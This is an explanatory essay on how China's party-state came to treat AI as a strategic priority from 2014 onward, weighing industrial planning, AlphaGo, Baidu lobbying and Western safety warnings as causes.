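# How China's government came to treat AI as strategically important, from AlphaGo to DeepSeek

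## How the Chinese state shows that it cares about a technology

China's government made artificial intelligence (AI) a national priority over about ten years. In 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed AI as one item in a policy on the internet. By 2026 the government was running AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through industry, science, services and government, and had agreed to hold talks on AI with the United States. Accounts differ on what drove the change. Some stress China's own industrial planning. Others stress a foreign shock, either in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat a champion at the board game Go, or in 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Other possible causes include US limits on chip sales, the ambitions of Chinese investors and founders, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. Another question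 is whether Chinese leaders came to see AI as important on their own, or partly because people in the West were warning that it could become dangerous.

### AI, large models, AGI and the people who warn about them

AI is software that does tasks people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face or translating a letter. Most of it now learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The meaning of the term has changed over time. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that around 2017 Chinese leaders mainly had particular uses in mind, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. An official who praised AI then was probably not thinking of anything like ChatGPT.

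"Large model" is the usual Chinese name for a large language model, or a similar general-purpose model, trained on very large amounts of data. ChatGPT runs on one. Earlier systems mostly did one job each, but a single large model can draft a contract, write a program and answer a medical question.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI, so the term alone is weak evidence that an official text refers to AGI.

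Western safety advocates are researchers, writers and organisations outside China who publicly warn that advanced AI could escape human control or cause catastrophe. A few, such as the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had argued this to a small audience since the early 2000s. The wider public began to hear these warnings in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. That year a group of scientists and entrepreneurs also founded the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter on AI safety research in January 2015. The warnings became much more prominent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to speak freely about the danger.

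### Who decides

China has two hierarchies, the Communist Party and the government, and the party outranks the government. The General Secretary, Xi Jinping since 2012, is at the top and leads the Politburo, some two dozen senior officials, and its smaller Standing Committee. Party commissions, each responsible for a field such as cyberspace or science, set the direction. The State Council turns that direction into national plans and supervises the ministries. The analyst Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the major plans to develop AI have come from the State Council, and almost all the binding rules from the agencies beneath it.

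Four of those agencies matter most. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and probably wrote most of the 2017 plan (the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses and technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, has great influence over funding and now coordinates AI policy across the ministries. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules. The CAC and the science ministry also serve as the offices of party commissions, which gives both easier access to the leadership.

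Provinces and cities then carry out most of the strategy. According to *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), Xi has moved strategy-making up into the party commissions, but local planning and industry offices still answer mainly to local leaders, who win promotion largely through visible economic growth.

### From a speech to a subsidy

*The Chinese Science and Technology Planning Sub-System* (Xiao, Xu and Naughton, 2022) traces in unusual detail how the national plan for science and technology innovation in 2016–2020 moved from office to office. The political line came first. In 2012 the party decided that innovation must be at the core of national development, and Xi repeated this to China's leading scientists and engineers on 9 June 2014. The text of his speech is in Huanqiu's *加快从要素驱动、投资规模驱动发展为主向以创新驱动发展为主的转变* (2016), whose title calls for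 a faster shift from growth through inputs and investment to growth through innovation.

By then the preparatory research was under way. In 2013 a group from 22 ministries, with more than 200 experts, had begun to evaluate the previous long-term plan. The science ministry started drafting in 2014 and seems to have sent a draft out for comment around August 2015. A committee of experts, a conference of ministries and the State Council each reviewed the final version, which ran to 78,000 characters. The State Council issued it in July 2016. The science ministry and other ministries then jointly released 39 plans that went into more detail, mostly in the spring of 2017. All 31 provinces and most cities also wrote their own plans. Xiao and colleagues put the total at well over 400.

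This chain of command is looser in practice than on paper. Five provinces published their plans before the national plan was final, Fujian three months before, so they can hardly have copied it. Local governments also chose different priorities and often missed their targets, which could mean that nobody pressed them hard or that planners forecast badly. But influence from above has grown. VoxChina's *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* compared the industries favoured by cities and by their provinces, and found that cities followed their provinces more closely from about 2013. It also found that new local leaders often bring along the priorities of their previous post.

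An example of the ministry stage for AI is MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, issued jointly with the CAC, the NDRC and other ministries. Its two appendices cover the uses of large models by industry, from new materials to aerospace.

Local governments carry out the policy with money and favours. A city can offer a company tax breaks, cheap land or a purchasing contract, or buy shares in it. It can also set up a government guidance fund, which invests public money in favoured industries, often beside private investors. The government supplies the first money and sets a target for the total, and a venture capital firm is supposed to help raise the rest and choose the companies. Wei, Ang and Jia's *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* counts 1,849 such funds by 2021, with a combined target of 10.18 trillion yuan (about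 $1.5 trillion). Only about a third of the funds had made any investment, and only 26 percent had reached their target, so the sum announced at a fund's launch is not a reliable guide to how much it will raise.

Local officials have an incentive to back the technologies Beijing favours, which creates another distortion. DiPippo and colleagues report that Xi himself complained about this at a conference in July 2025, noting that local officials always propose AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asking, "Should every province in the country be doing so?" A rush of local AI projects is therefore good evidence that officials have picked up a signal from Beijing, but it doesn't reliably show how strongly Beijing supports AI.

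### Five grades of state attention

"State attention" here means the observable priority that the party-state gives to a technology. It comes in five rising grades:

1. **A mention.** A party or government document names the technology among other things.
2. **A dedicated plan.** The State Council or a ministry issues a document about that technology in particular.
3. **Committed money.** Governments spend, or bind themselves to spend, public funds on it.
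4. **A body with authority.** Some commission or agency has the power to make other parts of the state cooperate on it.
5. **The top leader's own words.** The General Secretary speaks about it himself.

The leader's words are the strongest sign because his time is scarce and his officials control the occasion closely. The clearest case is the Politburo study session, where the top leaders hear an expert on one subject and the General Secretary then states the party's line on it. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that party staff choose the lecturer and shape the lecture to the leader's priorities. It also reports that one professor needed more than three months to prepare and that there can be three dress rehearsals. Officials reuse the General Secretary's remarks afterwards, as MIIT did when its 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted a 2019 study session. The sessions usually confirm a view the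 leader already holds, so his interest usually began earlier. The Politburo has held two sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025.

Electric cars show how the grades work, and that they need not arrive in order. The first mention came in the Five-Year Plan for 2001–2005, and ICCT, a clean-transport research organisation, traces the start of China's strategy to a project in that period under "863", a state research programme. Money followed in 2009, with a pilot scheme in selected cities and subsidies for buyers. The State Council did not issue a dedicated plan, *Planning for the Development of the Energy-Saving and New Energy Automobile Industry* (2012), until 28 June 2012, and the government aimed for five million cumulative sales by 2020. Xi spoke later still, in May 2014, when he said on a visit to the carmaker SAIC that the path to becoming a strong carmaking nation lay in new-energy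 vehicles. The Japan Times (2024) treats that speech as the industry's turning point, though it followed at least a decade of policy.

China's government spent an enormous amount on electric cars, but nobody knows exactly how much. *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates $230.9 billion for 2009–2023. This covers rebates to buyers, exemption from sales tax, charging points, research and government purchases. It leaves out cheap loans and local government shareholdings, such as the 5 billion yuan that the city of Hefei put into the carmaker NIO in 2020. The figure for the tax exemption is the weakest part of the estimate. Using the Chinese tax authority's own figure lowers the 2023 total from $45.3 billion to $22.9 billion. Estimates of AI spending deserve at least as much caution, since estimates for cars can differ by a factor of two even though cars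 can be counted.

Chen and Tang (2025), in *When China's Industrial Policy Works*, find that ministries, industry associations and local governments shared responsibility for the car industry, and that no agency had enough authority to coordinate them. Electric cars prospered anyway. Hydrogen cars received similar incentives for just as long without a comparable breakthrough, according to Mazzocco (2023), in *China's Electric Vehicle Industry's Internationalization*. The grades measure how much the state cares about a technology, not whether the technology succeeds. Mazzocco also doubts that the electric-car method would work for AI, since much of it consisted of making a product cheaper for consumers, and there is no similarly easy way to promote AI.

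### Why a document alone is weak evidence

The wording of a Chinese plan is an imperfect sign of the government's conviction, because drafts pass through many ministries and each has reasons to want its own programmes in the text. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) compares the 2017 plan to a list for Santa, with some phrases included only "to soothe ruffled feathers" in the bureaucracy. It also suggests that the science ministry had a motive for writing a grand AI plan, since it was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. On this reading, some of the plan's apparent national commitment to AI reflects one ministry's effort to secure work for itself.

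Plans are still useful evidence. Creemers and colleagues point out that officials use political capital on a State Council plan and that considerable resources follow. A document's issuer also matters, since the State Council outranks any ministry, as do its signatories and the order in which they signed. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order of signatures on a major regulation is one of the ways officials measure rank, with consequences for budgets and careers. New institutions set up after a plan are stronger evidence than its text, because somebody has to give up staff and powers to create them.

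Documents can also understate the state's attention to a technology. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government, but never announced it. Sheehan pieced this together from outside and is still unsure how the arrangement works. A measure based on what outsiders can observe will miss some of this unannounced attention, or date it too late.

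### Dated events, 2014 to 2026

- **June 2014:** Xi Jinping tells China's leading scientists and engineers that innovation must stand at the core of national development.
- **July 2015:** The State Council lists AI as one item in its Internet Plus policy.
- **March 2016:** AlphaGo beats the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol.
- **July 2017:** The State Council issues the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.
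- **October 2018:** The Politburo holds its first study session on AI.
- **October 2022:** The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- **August 2025:** The State Council issues its AI Plus plan.
- **May 2026:** China and the United States announce a government dialogue on AI after a summit between Xi and President Trump.

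## What it would mean for China's attention to be independent of Western warnings

People who warn that AI could become dangerous also have to explain that it could become powerful, and a government may take in only the part about power. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) calls the general problem an attention hazard, in which pointing to an especially potent idea raises the risk of harm even though the idea is already public. He reasons that an adversary must search among countless ways to do harm, so anybody who singles out the most potent ones shortens the search. For example, a country that talks constantly about defending itself against viral attacks may lead its enemies to think that viruses are a promising weapon.

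Bostrom also notes that a demonstration alone can spread a dangerous idea. Once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, every other country knows that such a bomb works. This matters for China because AlphaGo was a demonstration, whereas *Superintelligence* was an argument. Silence is not safe either, because clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire. An adversary who notices the secrecy may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom hoped that research on threats to humanity's survival would do more good than harm, and published *Superintelligence* three years later.

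Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies the worry to AI in the Cold Takes post *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. He imagines someone telling a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it carelessly could be dangerous. The friend accepts only the claim about power, because it is easier to grasp, and rushes to help the right people or countries build AI first. Karnofsky calls this way of thinking the "competition frame" and contrasts it with the "caution frame", in which a careless race could ruin everybody.

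Karnofsky says he has seen something like this happen several times, but he gives no examples, so outsiders cannot check. He worries especially about governments, because he thinks they care much more about staying ahead of other countries than about dangers all countries share. In the Cold Takes post *How major governments can help with the most important century*, he adds that anyone who urges a government to act on AI also draws its attention to AI, and can't easily predict what it will then do. He still disagrees with people who think raising awareness has so far done more harm than good.

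China is a good test of the worry that warnings about AI can encourage a race. It has the money and the engineers to join one, and its government made AI a priority in the same decade in which Western warnings became prominent. Whether those warnings influenced China also matters for current policy. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears Americans argue that the United States should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. If Western warnings helped to create China's interest in AI, the people giving them should weigh that effect against the benefits, but staying silent would not have helped if China would have become interested anyway.

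### The claim in four premises

The claim that China's attention to AI was independent of the warnings rests on four premises:

1. State attention began before the warnings reached Chinese officials.
2. Other causes were enough to produce it.
3. Those causes were not themselves products of the warnings.
4. What China's leaders recognised is the thing that people feared they would recognise.

China's attention to AI was independent of Western warnings if it would have come at about the same time, and been about as strong, without them. This could be true even if many senior Chinese officials knew of the warnings, as long as other causes were enough to produce that attention and did not themselves result from the warnings.

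The premise that China's attention came before the warnings could be false if officials heard warnings privately, years before any document records them. It could also hold only for slight, early attention. The mention in the 2015 internet policy might have come before any warning reached Beijing, and the dedicated plan, the funding and Xi's own statements after, so the premise needs checking for each level of attention. The relevant date is when a warning reached Beijing, not when it was published. There is no reason to assume, for instance, that Chinese planners were among Yudkowsky's few early readers.

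For China's attention to AI to have been independent of Western warnings, other causes must together explain both how much attention AI received and when. Industrial planning, for example, might explain why a plan included AI alongside other technologies, but not why AI later took priority over them. The warnings could have caused that later change.

Even an event that was enough on its own to draw China's attention may have resulted from the warnings. Suppose a Western company built the program that shocked Beijing, and its founders had started the company because they feared AI. The warnings would then have influenced China without any Chinese official hearing them. Such influence is easy to overlook because it would leave no trace in Chinese documents.

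The last premise fails if China's leaders came to value AI as a useful technology but never took much interest in AGI. Their attention to AI might then be entirely independent, but that would tell us little about the original worry, a race to build machines that surpass people, because a government can subsidise factory robots on its own initiative and still need somebody else to draw its attention to AGI. There is some evidence that China's leaders are less interested in AGI than in AI generally. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI Plus plan never refers to AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every new development into a story about AGI, and that China's political leaders do not. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks Chinese companies are more serious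 about AGI than most people believe. Both could be right, since Sheehan is describing the leadership and Chorzempa the companies.

### Four routes of influence

Officials could have heard the warnings directly, by reading a translated book, attending a conference or meeting an advocate. Karnofsky's story about the friend fits this route best. But an official who heard in 2014 that machines might exterminate humanity may have concluded that the speaker was odd. Bostrom describes a related problem in academia, where some topics attract so many crackpots that serious people avoid them to protect their reputations.

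Chinese scientists and company founders could also have passed the warnings on, probably with changes. A scientist who wants a grant has good reason to repeat that AI will be powerful and to leave out that it may be dangerous. However, contact with Western researchers doesn't always involve warnings. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes how Yu Kai, an AI researcher who had met Geoffrey Hinton at a research conference, later joined the Chinese internet company Baidu. After Hinton and two students published a striking result on image recognition in 2012, Baidu offered them $12 million to come to Beijing. Baidu was responding to the result, not to a warning. This route counts only if the scientist or founder passed on the warning itself, or at least the idea of superhuman AI.

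Another route runs through Western AI laboratories whose founders took the warnings seriously and then built the systems that impressed China. In 2010, as Metz and colleagues report, Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm put in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became the company's first major backer. OpenAI grew out of a dinner in the summer of 2015, a few weeks after Elon Musk and Google's Larry Page had quarrelled over whether AI would destroy humanity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", and had helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduces the post, presents it as a retort to a critic, so Altman may have been exaggerating. The founders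 also had motives other than fear. Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, told TIME that he first put even odds on human-level AI by 2028 after reading a book by Ray Kurzweil, an enthusiast for the technology. According to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, as quoted in a LessWrong book review, Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", the people who expected machine intelligence to transform the world.

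The remaining route is American policy. People who fear advanced AI may persuade Washington to keep it from China, and Beijing may conclude from the restrictions that AI is worth having. Transformer, citing a report in WIRED, attributes the key work on the October 2022 chip controls to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy funded the think tank and is also Transformer's main funder, so this is not a hostile account.

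The same article describes many people with other motives. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired a commission that called in 2021 for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited the Chinese threat when they pressed for a bigger Pentagon budget for AI. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", which one official later judged to be a sales pitch. Safety advocates shouldn't be blamed for any attention that salesmen drew to AI. Influence also ran from China to America. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when the State Council published its plan.

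### Tests of influence

The only way to refute a claim of influence outright is to show that the supposed influence came too late. If a ministry drafted an AI plan before a warning reached anyone in Beijing, the warning did not cause the draft. Similarly, the October 2022 chip controls cannot explain the 2017 plan. *Superintelligence* and Hawking's remark to the BBC both came before the State Council mentioned AI in July 2015, but that is weak evidence that they influenced it, because Hinton's result and Baidu's offer came before it too. Publication dates can also mislead, because Chinese plans take years to write. A warning from 2015 could have affected the final wording of the 2016 science plan, but not the decision to start work on it in 2013.

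A citation of a Western warning in a Chinese government document would show that someone in the government knew of the warning. It would only suggest that the warning changed anything, since officials may cite a famous name to support a decision they have already made. A lack of citations is even weaker evidence of independence, because state plans seldom name their sources and leaders rarely publish what they read.

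Repeating a distinctive idea can reveal an influence that nobody acknowledges. An official who calls AI important for economic growth could have picked up that idea anywhere. Transformer lists three more unusual beliefs that spread among American policymakers after ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. If all three appeared together in a Chinese leader's speech, he had probably borrowed them, though the source might be a company executive or a novelist rather than a safety advocate. The phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* is too ambiguous to count as evidence of borrowing.

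Lastly, other causes may have been strong enough by themselves. Electric cars received four of the five grades of state attention, lacking only a body with authority, and this didn't require warnings that cars might cause human extinction. The Chinese state can evidently give a technology this much attention for ordinary industrial reasons, so its attention to AI could plausibly have been independent of Western warnings, though the comparison doesn't prove that it was.

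### Two thought experiments

Suppose the advocates fall silent at the start of 2014 and the laboratories carry on as before. *Superintelligence* and the 2015 open letter on AI safety are never published. AlphaGo still beats Lee Sedol in March 2016, before an audience that Metz and colleagues put at 200 million, and ChatGPT still appears in November 2022. Assuming that OpenAI still exists is somewhat artificial, because an argument about the danger of AI helped to start it. China's science ministry still wants a grand plan to keep itself relevant. It is hard to see why the 2017 plan would disappear.

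It is less certain that the chip controls would have happened as they did. Schmidt and the defence contractors would still have wanted to stay ahead of China, but without officials who took AGI seriously, Washington might have acted later or more narrowly. China's government might also have paid less attention to the dangers of AI, as distinct from its uses. So if the advocates affected China other than through the laboratories, the effect most likely shows in the chip controls and in what Chinese officials wrote about risk.

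Even if DeepMind and OpenAI had also never existed, deep learning, the method behind both companies' systems, would probably still have become an industry. Few investors cared about AGI in 2010, and Thiel backed DeepMind partly because the idea was unfashionable. By late 2012, according to the book review, he had stopped investing more because the field had become too expensive and too mainstream. Companies were then bidding for Hinton's team, and the price rose from Baidu's $12 million to $44 million, with Google and Baidu the last two bidders. Hinton was not acting on the warnings either. Legg told TIME that until 2023 Hinton had thought Legg's forecast "pretty crazy". So even without the advocates, a large Chinese company would have wanted this technology badly by 2012.

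Without DeepMind, the shock of an AI victory at Go might have reached Beijing much later, since most researchers had expected it to take another ten years. ChatGPT might also have come later without OpenAI. According to the review's summary of Mallaby's account, AI companies were generally cautious about releasing new models, but OpenAI hurried because of a false rumour that its rival Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The reviewer is unconvinced, because the book itself suggests that Altman and Musk started one for reasons unrelated to China. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, Beijing would probably still have supported AI as one of several favoured industries, but perhaps later and with less urgency.

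If China's attention would have been much the same in both cases, it was independent in the strongest sense. If it would have continued without the advocates but not without the laboratories, the warnings influenced China only by prompting a few Western founders to build things that Beijing noticed. The case that keeps the laboratories is the better guide for somebody deciding today whether to warn the public about AI, because the laboratories already exist and would remain even if that person said nothing.

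## Chinese AI policy before AlphaGo, 2014 to 2016

Before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, China's leaders talked much more about robots than about AI. When they did mention AI, it was usually as one of the technologies that would make robots better. This interest was not new. Yujia He (2017), in *How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future*, traces state support for AI-related technology to February 2006, when the State Council put smart robots and smart sensors among the "frontier technologies" in its long-term science plan. By 2013 robots had a policy document of their own, an MIIT guideline on the industrial robot industry. These are the main central documents that followed, with the grade of attention each gave to AI and to robots:

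| Date | Document | Issuer | AI | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Speech to the science academies | Xi Jinping | Mention | Top leader's own words |
| May 2015 | Made in China 2025 | State Council | Mention at most | Mention, as a priority field |
| July 2015 | Internet Plus opinions | State Council | Mention, last of eleven items | Mention |
| March 2016 | 13th Five-Year Plan | National People's Congress | Mention | Mention |
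| April 2016 | Robotics Industry Development Plan | MIIT, NDRC, finance ministry | Mention at most | Dedicated plan |
| May 2016 | Three-year Internet Plus AI plan | NDRC, science ministry, MIIT, CAC | Dedicated plan | Mention, one of nine projects |

### Xi Jinping and the "robot revolution"

Xi discussed AI on 9 June 2014, in a speech to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to the published text, he told the scientists that he had read a briefing on the "robot revolution" a few days earlier. According to the briefing, robots could set off a third industrial revolution, and China would become the largest market for them. Xi said that AI, 3D printing, cloud computing and big data were helping to make robots cheaper and better, and that some AI robots could already think and learn for themselves to a considerable degree. He asked whether Chinese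 technology and manufacturing could cope with the competition, and said that China must improve its robots and take as much of the market as possible.

Xi said this himself, but he was talking about robots, and he ended the passage by saying that there were many other new fields like this one. When he mentioned machines that think, he was more likely repeating the briefing than showing an early interest in AGI, since the same sentence covers military drones, driverless cars and household robots, and the lesson he drew was about market share.

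Xi gave this speech a few weeks before Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and six months before Hawking's remark to the BBC, so neither can have prompted it. Whoever wrote the briefing might have read earlier warnings, but Xi repeated a forecast of a market worth trillions of dollars from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, and a saying that robots are the pearl on the crown of manufacturing.

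Officials were still using the passage seventeen months later. *Chinese Vice President Li Yuanchao's opening remarks at the World Robot Conference* (2015) repeats the passage's references to the pearl, the trillions of dollars and the robots that think for themselves. In a letter to the conference, Xi called the "intelligent industry", with robotics as its chief example, an important sign of innovation. Li named AI, new materials and new energy among the fields that robotics draws on. He also listed some unsolved problems, such as connecting brains to computers and getting robots to maintain themselves, but did not include keeping robots under control.

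### Two State Council documents in 2015

The State Council issued Made in China 2025, its plan to modernise manufacturing, in May 2015. *Made in China 2025* (2022), a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the aims as a larger share of world markets and less dependence on foreign manufactured goods. One of the plan's priority fields was robots and high-end machine tools. A Chinese explainer, *《中国制造2025》规划系列解读之推动机器人发展* (2015), quotes the passage on robots. The passage mostly lists customers, from carmakers and chemical plants to the defence industry and hospitals, and components that China still had trouble making, such as gear reducers, servo motors and controllers.

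Two months later, AI got its own item in the State Council's Internet Plus opinions. Premier Li Keqiang had called for an Internet Plus policy in his annual report to the legislature in March 2015. Ten departments, including the NDRC, began drafting it that month, and a State Council meeting approved it on 24 June. DigiChina's English translation, *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the "Internet Plus" Plan* (2015), covers eleven fields, beginning with start-ups and manufacturing and ending with environmental protection and AI. The State Council wanted computing clusters for very large-scale deep learning, databases for training AI systems, and more AI in homes, cars, security equipment, phones and robots. It put the NDRC in the lead, with the science ministry, MIIT and the CAC.

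Officials were evidently keener to publicise other parts of the policy than the AI item. In the transcript of a press briefing on 26 June (State Council, 2015), senior NDRC and MIIT officials explained the policy at length. They talked about ride-hailing apps, online medical appointments and clothes made to order, but neither they nor the reporters mentioned AI.

### Robin Li's "China Brain"

The search company Baidu may have influenced the AI item. Its chief executive, Robin Li, was a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets every March at the same time as the legislature. *Robin Li's proposal focuses on healthcare and technology* (Meng, 2015) reports that Li proposed a national AI project called "China Brain" at the 2015 session.

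He made the case in the Great Hall of the People on 9 March. As Huanqiu reported, he compared the project to the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project, which he credited with giving American industry its lead. He pointed out that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had been supporting AI since 2010, and that the European Union's Human Brain Project was expected to cost €1.19 billion. He argued that China was not far behind in AI, so it had an unusually good chance to overtake. He asked for special state funds and a shared platform with several hundred thousand servers. He also wanted research teams to compete for support, instead of officials picking the winners in advance. The uses he had in mind included new drugs, driverless cars and unmanned weapons.

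Robin Li was also promoting his own business. Baidu had hired the American AI researcher Andrew Ng in May 2014, and MIT Technology Review reported that the company planned to spend $300 million over five years on a Silicon Valley laboratory and a development office. A national platform would have shifted some of these costs onto the state. Baidu eventually benefited. According to Yujia He, China's first national laboratory for deep learning opened at the company in March 2017.

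The State Council's AI item resembles Robin Li's proposal. Li had asked for a platform offering basic AI resources and public services, and four months later the State Council called for almost the same thing in almost the same words. Both texts also mention software that can make sense of a complex environment around a car. Drafting began in the month Li spoke, so the officials could have taken these ideas from him. They could also have got them from the experts he had consulted, and they said they had gathered opinions widely. Li got much less than he wanted, because AI was the last item on a list, had no fund of its own, and did not become a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

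His speech shows Western influence, but from governments that were funding AI rather than from people who were worried about it. He was asking for money, so his silence about the danger is only weak evidence that he was unaware of the warnings.

### Slower growth, higher wages and foreign parts

Xi's main argument in 2014 was that China could no longer grow by using more and more labour, capital and raw materials. He told the academies that the economy was large but not strong, and fast-growing but not of high quality. If 1.3 billion Chinese consumed as much per head as the billion or so people in rich countries, he said, the world would not have enough resources. Officials soon called slower growth the "new normal", and the State Council presented Internet Plus as a way to adapt to it.

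Labour was also getting scarcer and more expensive. The population aged 16 to 59 shrank by 3.71 million in 2014, according to the national statistics bureau. The engineer Tan Jianrong, quoted in *Science & Technology Review*, says that the country's demographic advantage is disappearing and that machines will inevitably replace workers. Robohub's *What's propelling China's industrial robot revolution* (2015) cites an estimate that an industrial robot paid for itself in 1.7 years in 2015, compared with 11.8 years in 2008. It also reports that after Xi's speech the government gave robot makers subsidies and tax refunds, and offered tax breaks to factories that bought robots.

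Most of those robots were foreign. Wang Feiyue (2015), in *机器人的未来发展*, an article on the future of robots, reports that China bought about 57,000 industrial robots in 2014, roughly a quarter of the world's sales. In 2013, Chinese companies supplied only about 15 percent of the Chinese market. Ray (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, explains that these companies could build a robot's body but had trouble with the parts that need precision engineering. Xi had complained in his speech that foreigners still controlled the core technology in key fields, and said that China must not become a technological vassal of other countries. The same worry led to a national fund for the chip industry in 2014. It also appears in a party strategy from May 2016, translated by CSET as *Outline of the National Innovation-Driven Development Strategy*, which lists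 industries that need more domestic innovation.

Local governments responded so eagerly that Wang compared the result to the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign. Ray cites a count of 40 robot industrial parks that China had built or begun since 2014. Much like electric cars, robots had a dedicated plan, public money and the top leader's attention.

These motives don't depend on AlphaGo or Western warnings. They easily explain why the state wanted more automation, but they explain its interest in AI less well. Dependence on foreign suppliers was a serious problem in robot parts, but Robin Li argued that China had nearly caught up in AI. A country short of workers needs better machines of many kinds, so a labour shortage alone would not make AI more important than other technologies.

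### March and April 2016

The 13th Five-Year Plan, for 2016–2020, was the first five-year plan to use the term "artificial intelligence", according to Ray. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, received the draft on 5 March 2016, four days before AlphaGo's first game against Lee, and approved it on 16 March, the day after the last game. The State Council had already given AI an item of its own the previous summer, so the match isn't needed to explain the mention, though someone could have added it while the legislature had the draft.

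AlphaGo is even less necessary to explain the robotics plan of April 2016. In it, MIIT, the finance ministry and the NDRC set out to reduce China's dependence on foreign components, put more robots into factories and increase sales of Chinese robots. Ray notes that these were the goals of earlier policy, and MIIT had been pursuing them since 2013.

Companies continued to press the government on AI. *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议*, a set of proposals by Tsinghua University professor Deng Zhidong (2016), reports that Robin Li and Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, both used the March 2016 meetings to call for AI to become a national strategy. The meetings overlapped with the match, so they may have made their appeals before or during it. They could have cited AlphaGo in either case, because DeepMind had announced it in *Nature* in January. Li had made much the same request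 a year earlier, without that example.

### Did AlphaGo produce the May 2016 plan?

The first central plan devoted to AI is the hardest of these documents to interpret. The NDRC announced it on 23 May 2016, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out three-year program for AI growth* (2016), and issued it jointly with the science ministry, MIIT and the CAC. The announcement came about ten weeks after AlphaGo's last game, which suggests, but does not show, that the match caused the plan.

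The plan's text points to an earlier origin. CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2022) translates the plan in full, and its opening sentence presents it as a way to carry out the State Council's Internet Plus opinions of 2015. The plan's three main chapters, on new AI industries, smart products and smart devices, take their subjects and much of their wording from the three paragraphs of the opinions' AI item, and the 2018 deadline is the same. The ministries added details such as drones, virtual reality and computing modelled on the brain. They did not mention Go, DeepMind or reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, although this was part of what made AlphaGo work. Where they wrote about safety, they mostly meant cybersecurity and physical hazards such as fires and epidemics.

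Follow-up plans like this were routine. MIIT wrote its own action plan for 2015–2018 to carry out the same opinions in manufacturing. At the June 2015 briefing, the NDRC's Lin Nianxiu said that work had begun on a set of major Internet Plus projects and that his commission was drawing up the plans with other departments. The May 2016 plan consists largely of nine such projects. But Lin did not say that any of the projects would be about AI, and no public document gives a start date for work on the AI plan.

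The plan begins with a slogan about innovative, coordinated, green, open and shared development, which the party had adopted for the 13th Five-Year Plan in autumn 2015. The ministries therefore wrote or revised that sentence in autumn 2015 at the earliest, but they could have started work on the plan either before or after the match. Ten departments had drafted the much longer Internet Plus opinions in under four months, so four could have produced a short AI plan in the ten weeks after the match, especially with the 2015 text to copy from.

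AlphaGo therefore probably had little effect on what the plan covered, but it could have affected when the ministries released it, how much they publicised it, or how ambitious they made it. The goal of a market worth 100 billion yuan by 2018 is the most likely late addition, because the AI item of 2015 contains no such figure. China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth* (2016) reported the goal as more than 100 billion yuan ($15.26 billion), while the Chinese text gives only an order of magnitude, a market "at the hundred-billion level". The number may also just be conventional, since six months earlier China Daily's *China looks overseas in robotics push* (2015) had given a forecast of more than 100 billion yuan for robots by 2020.

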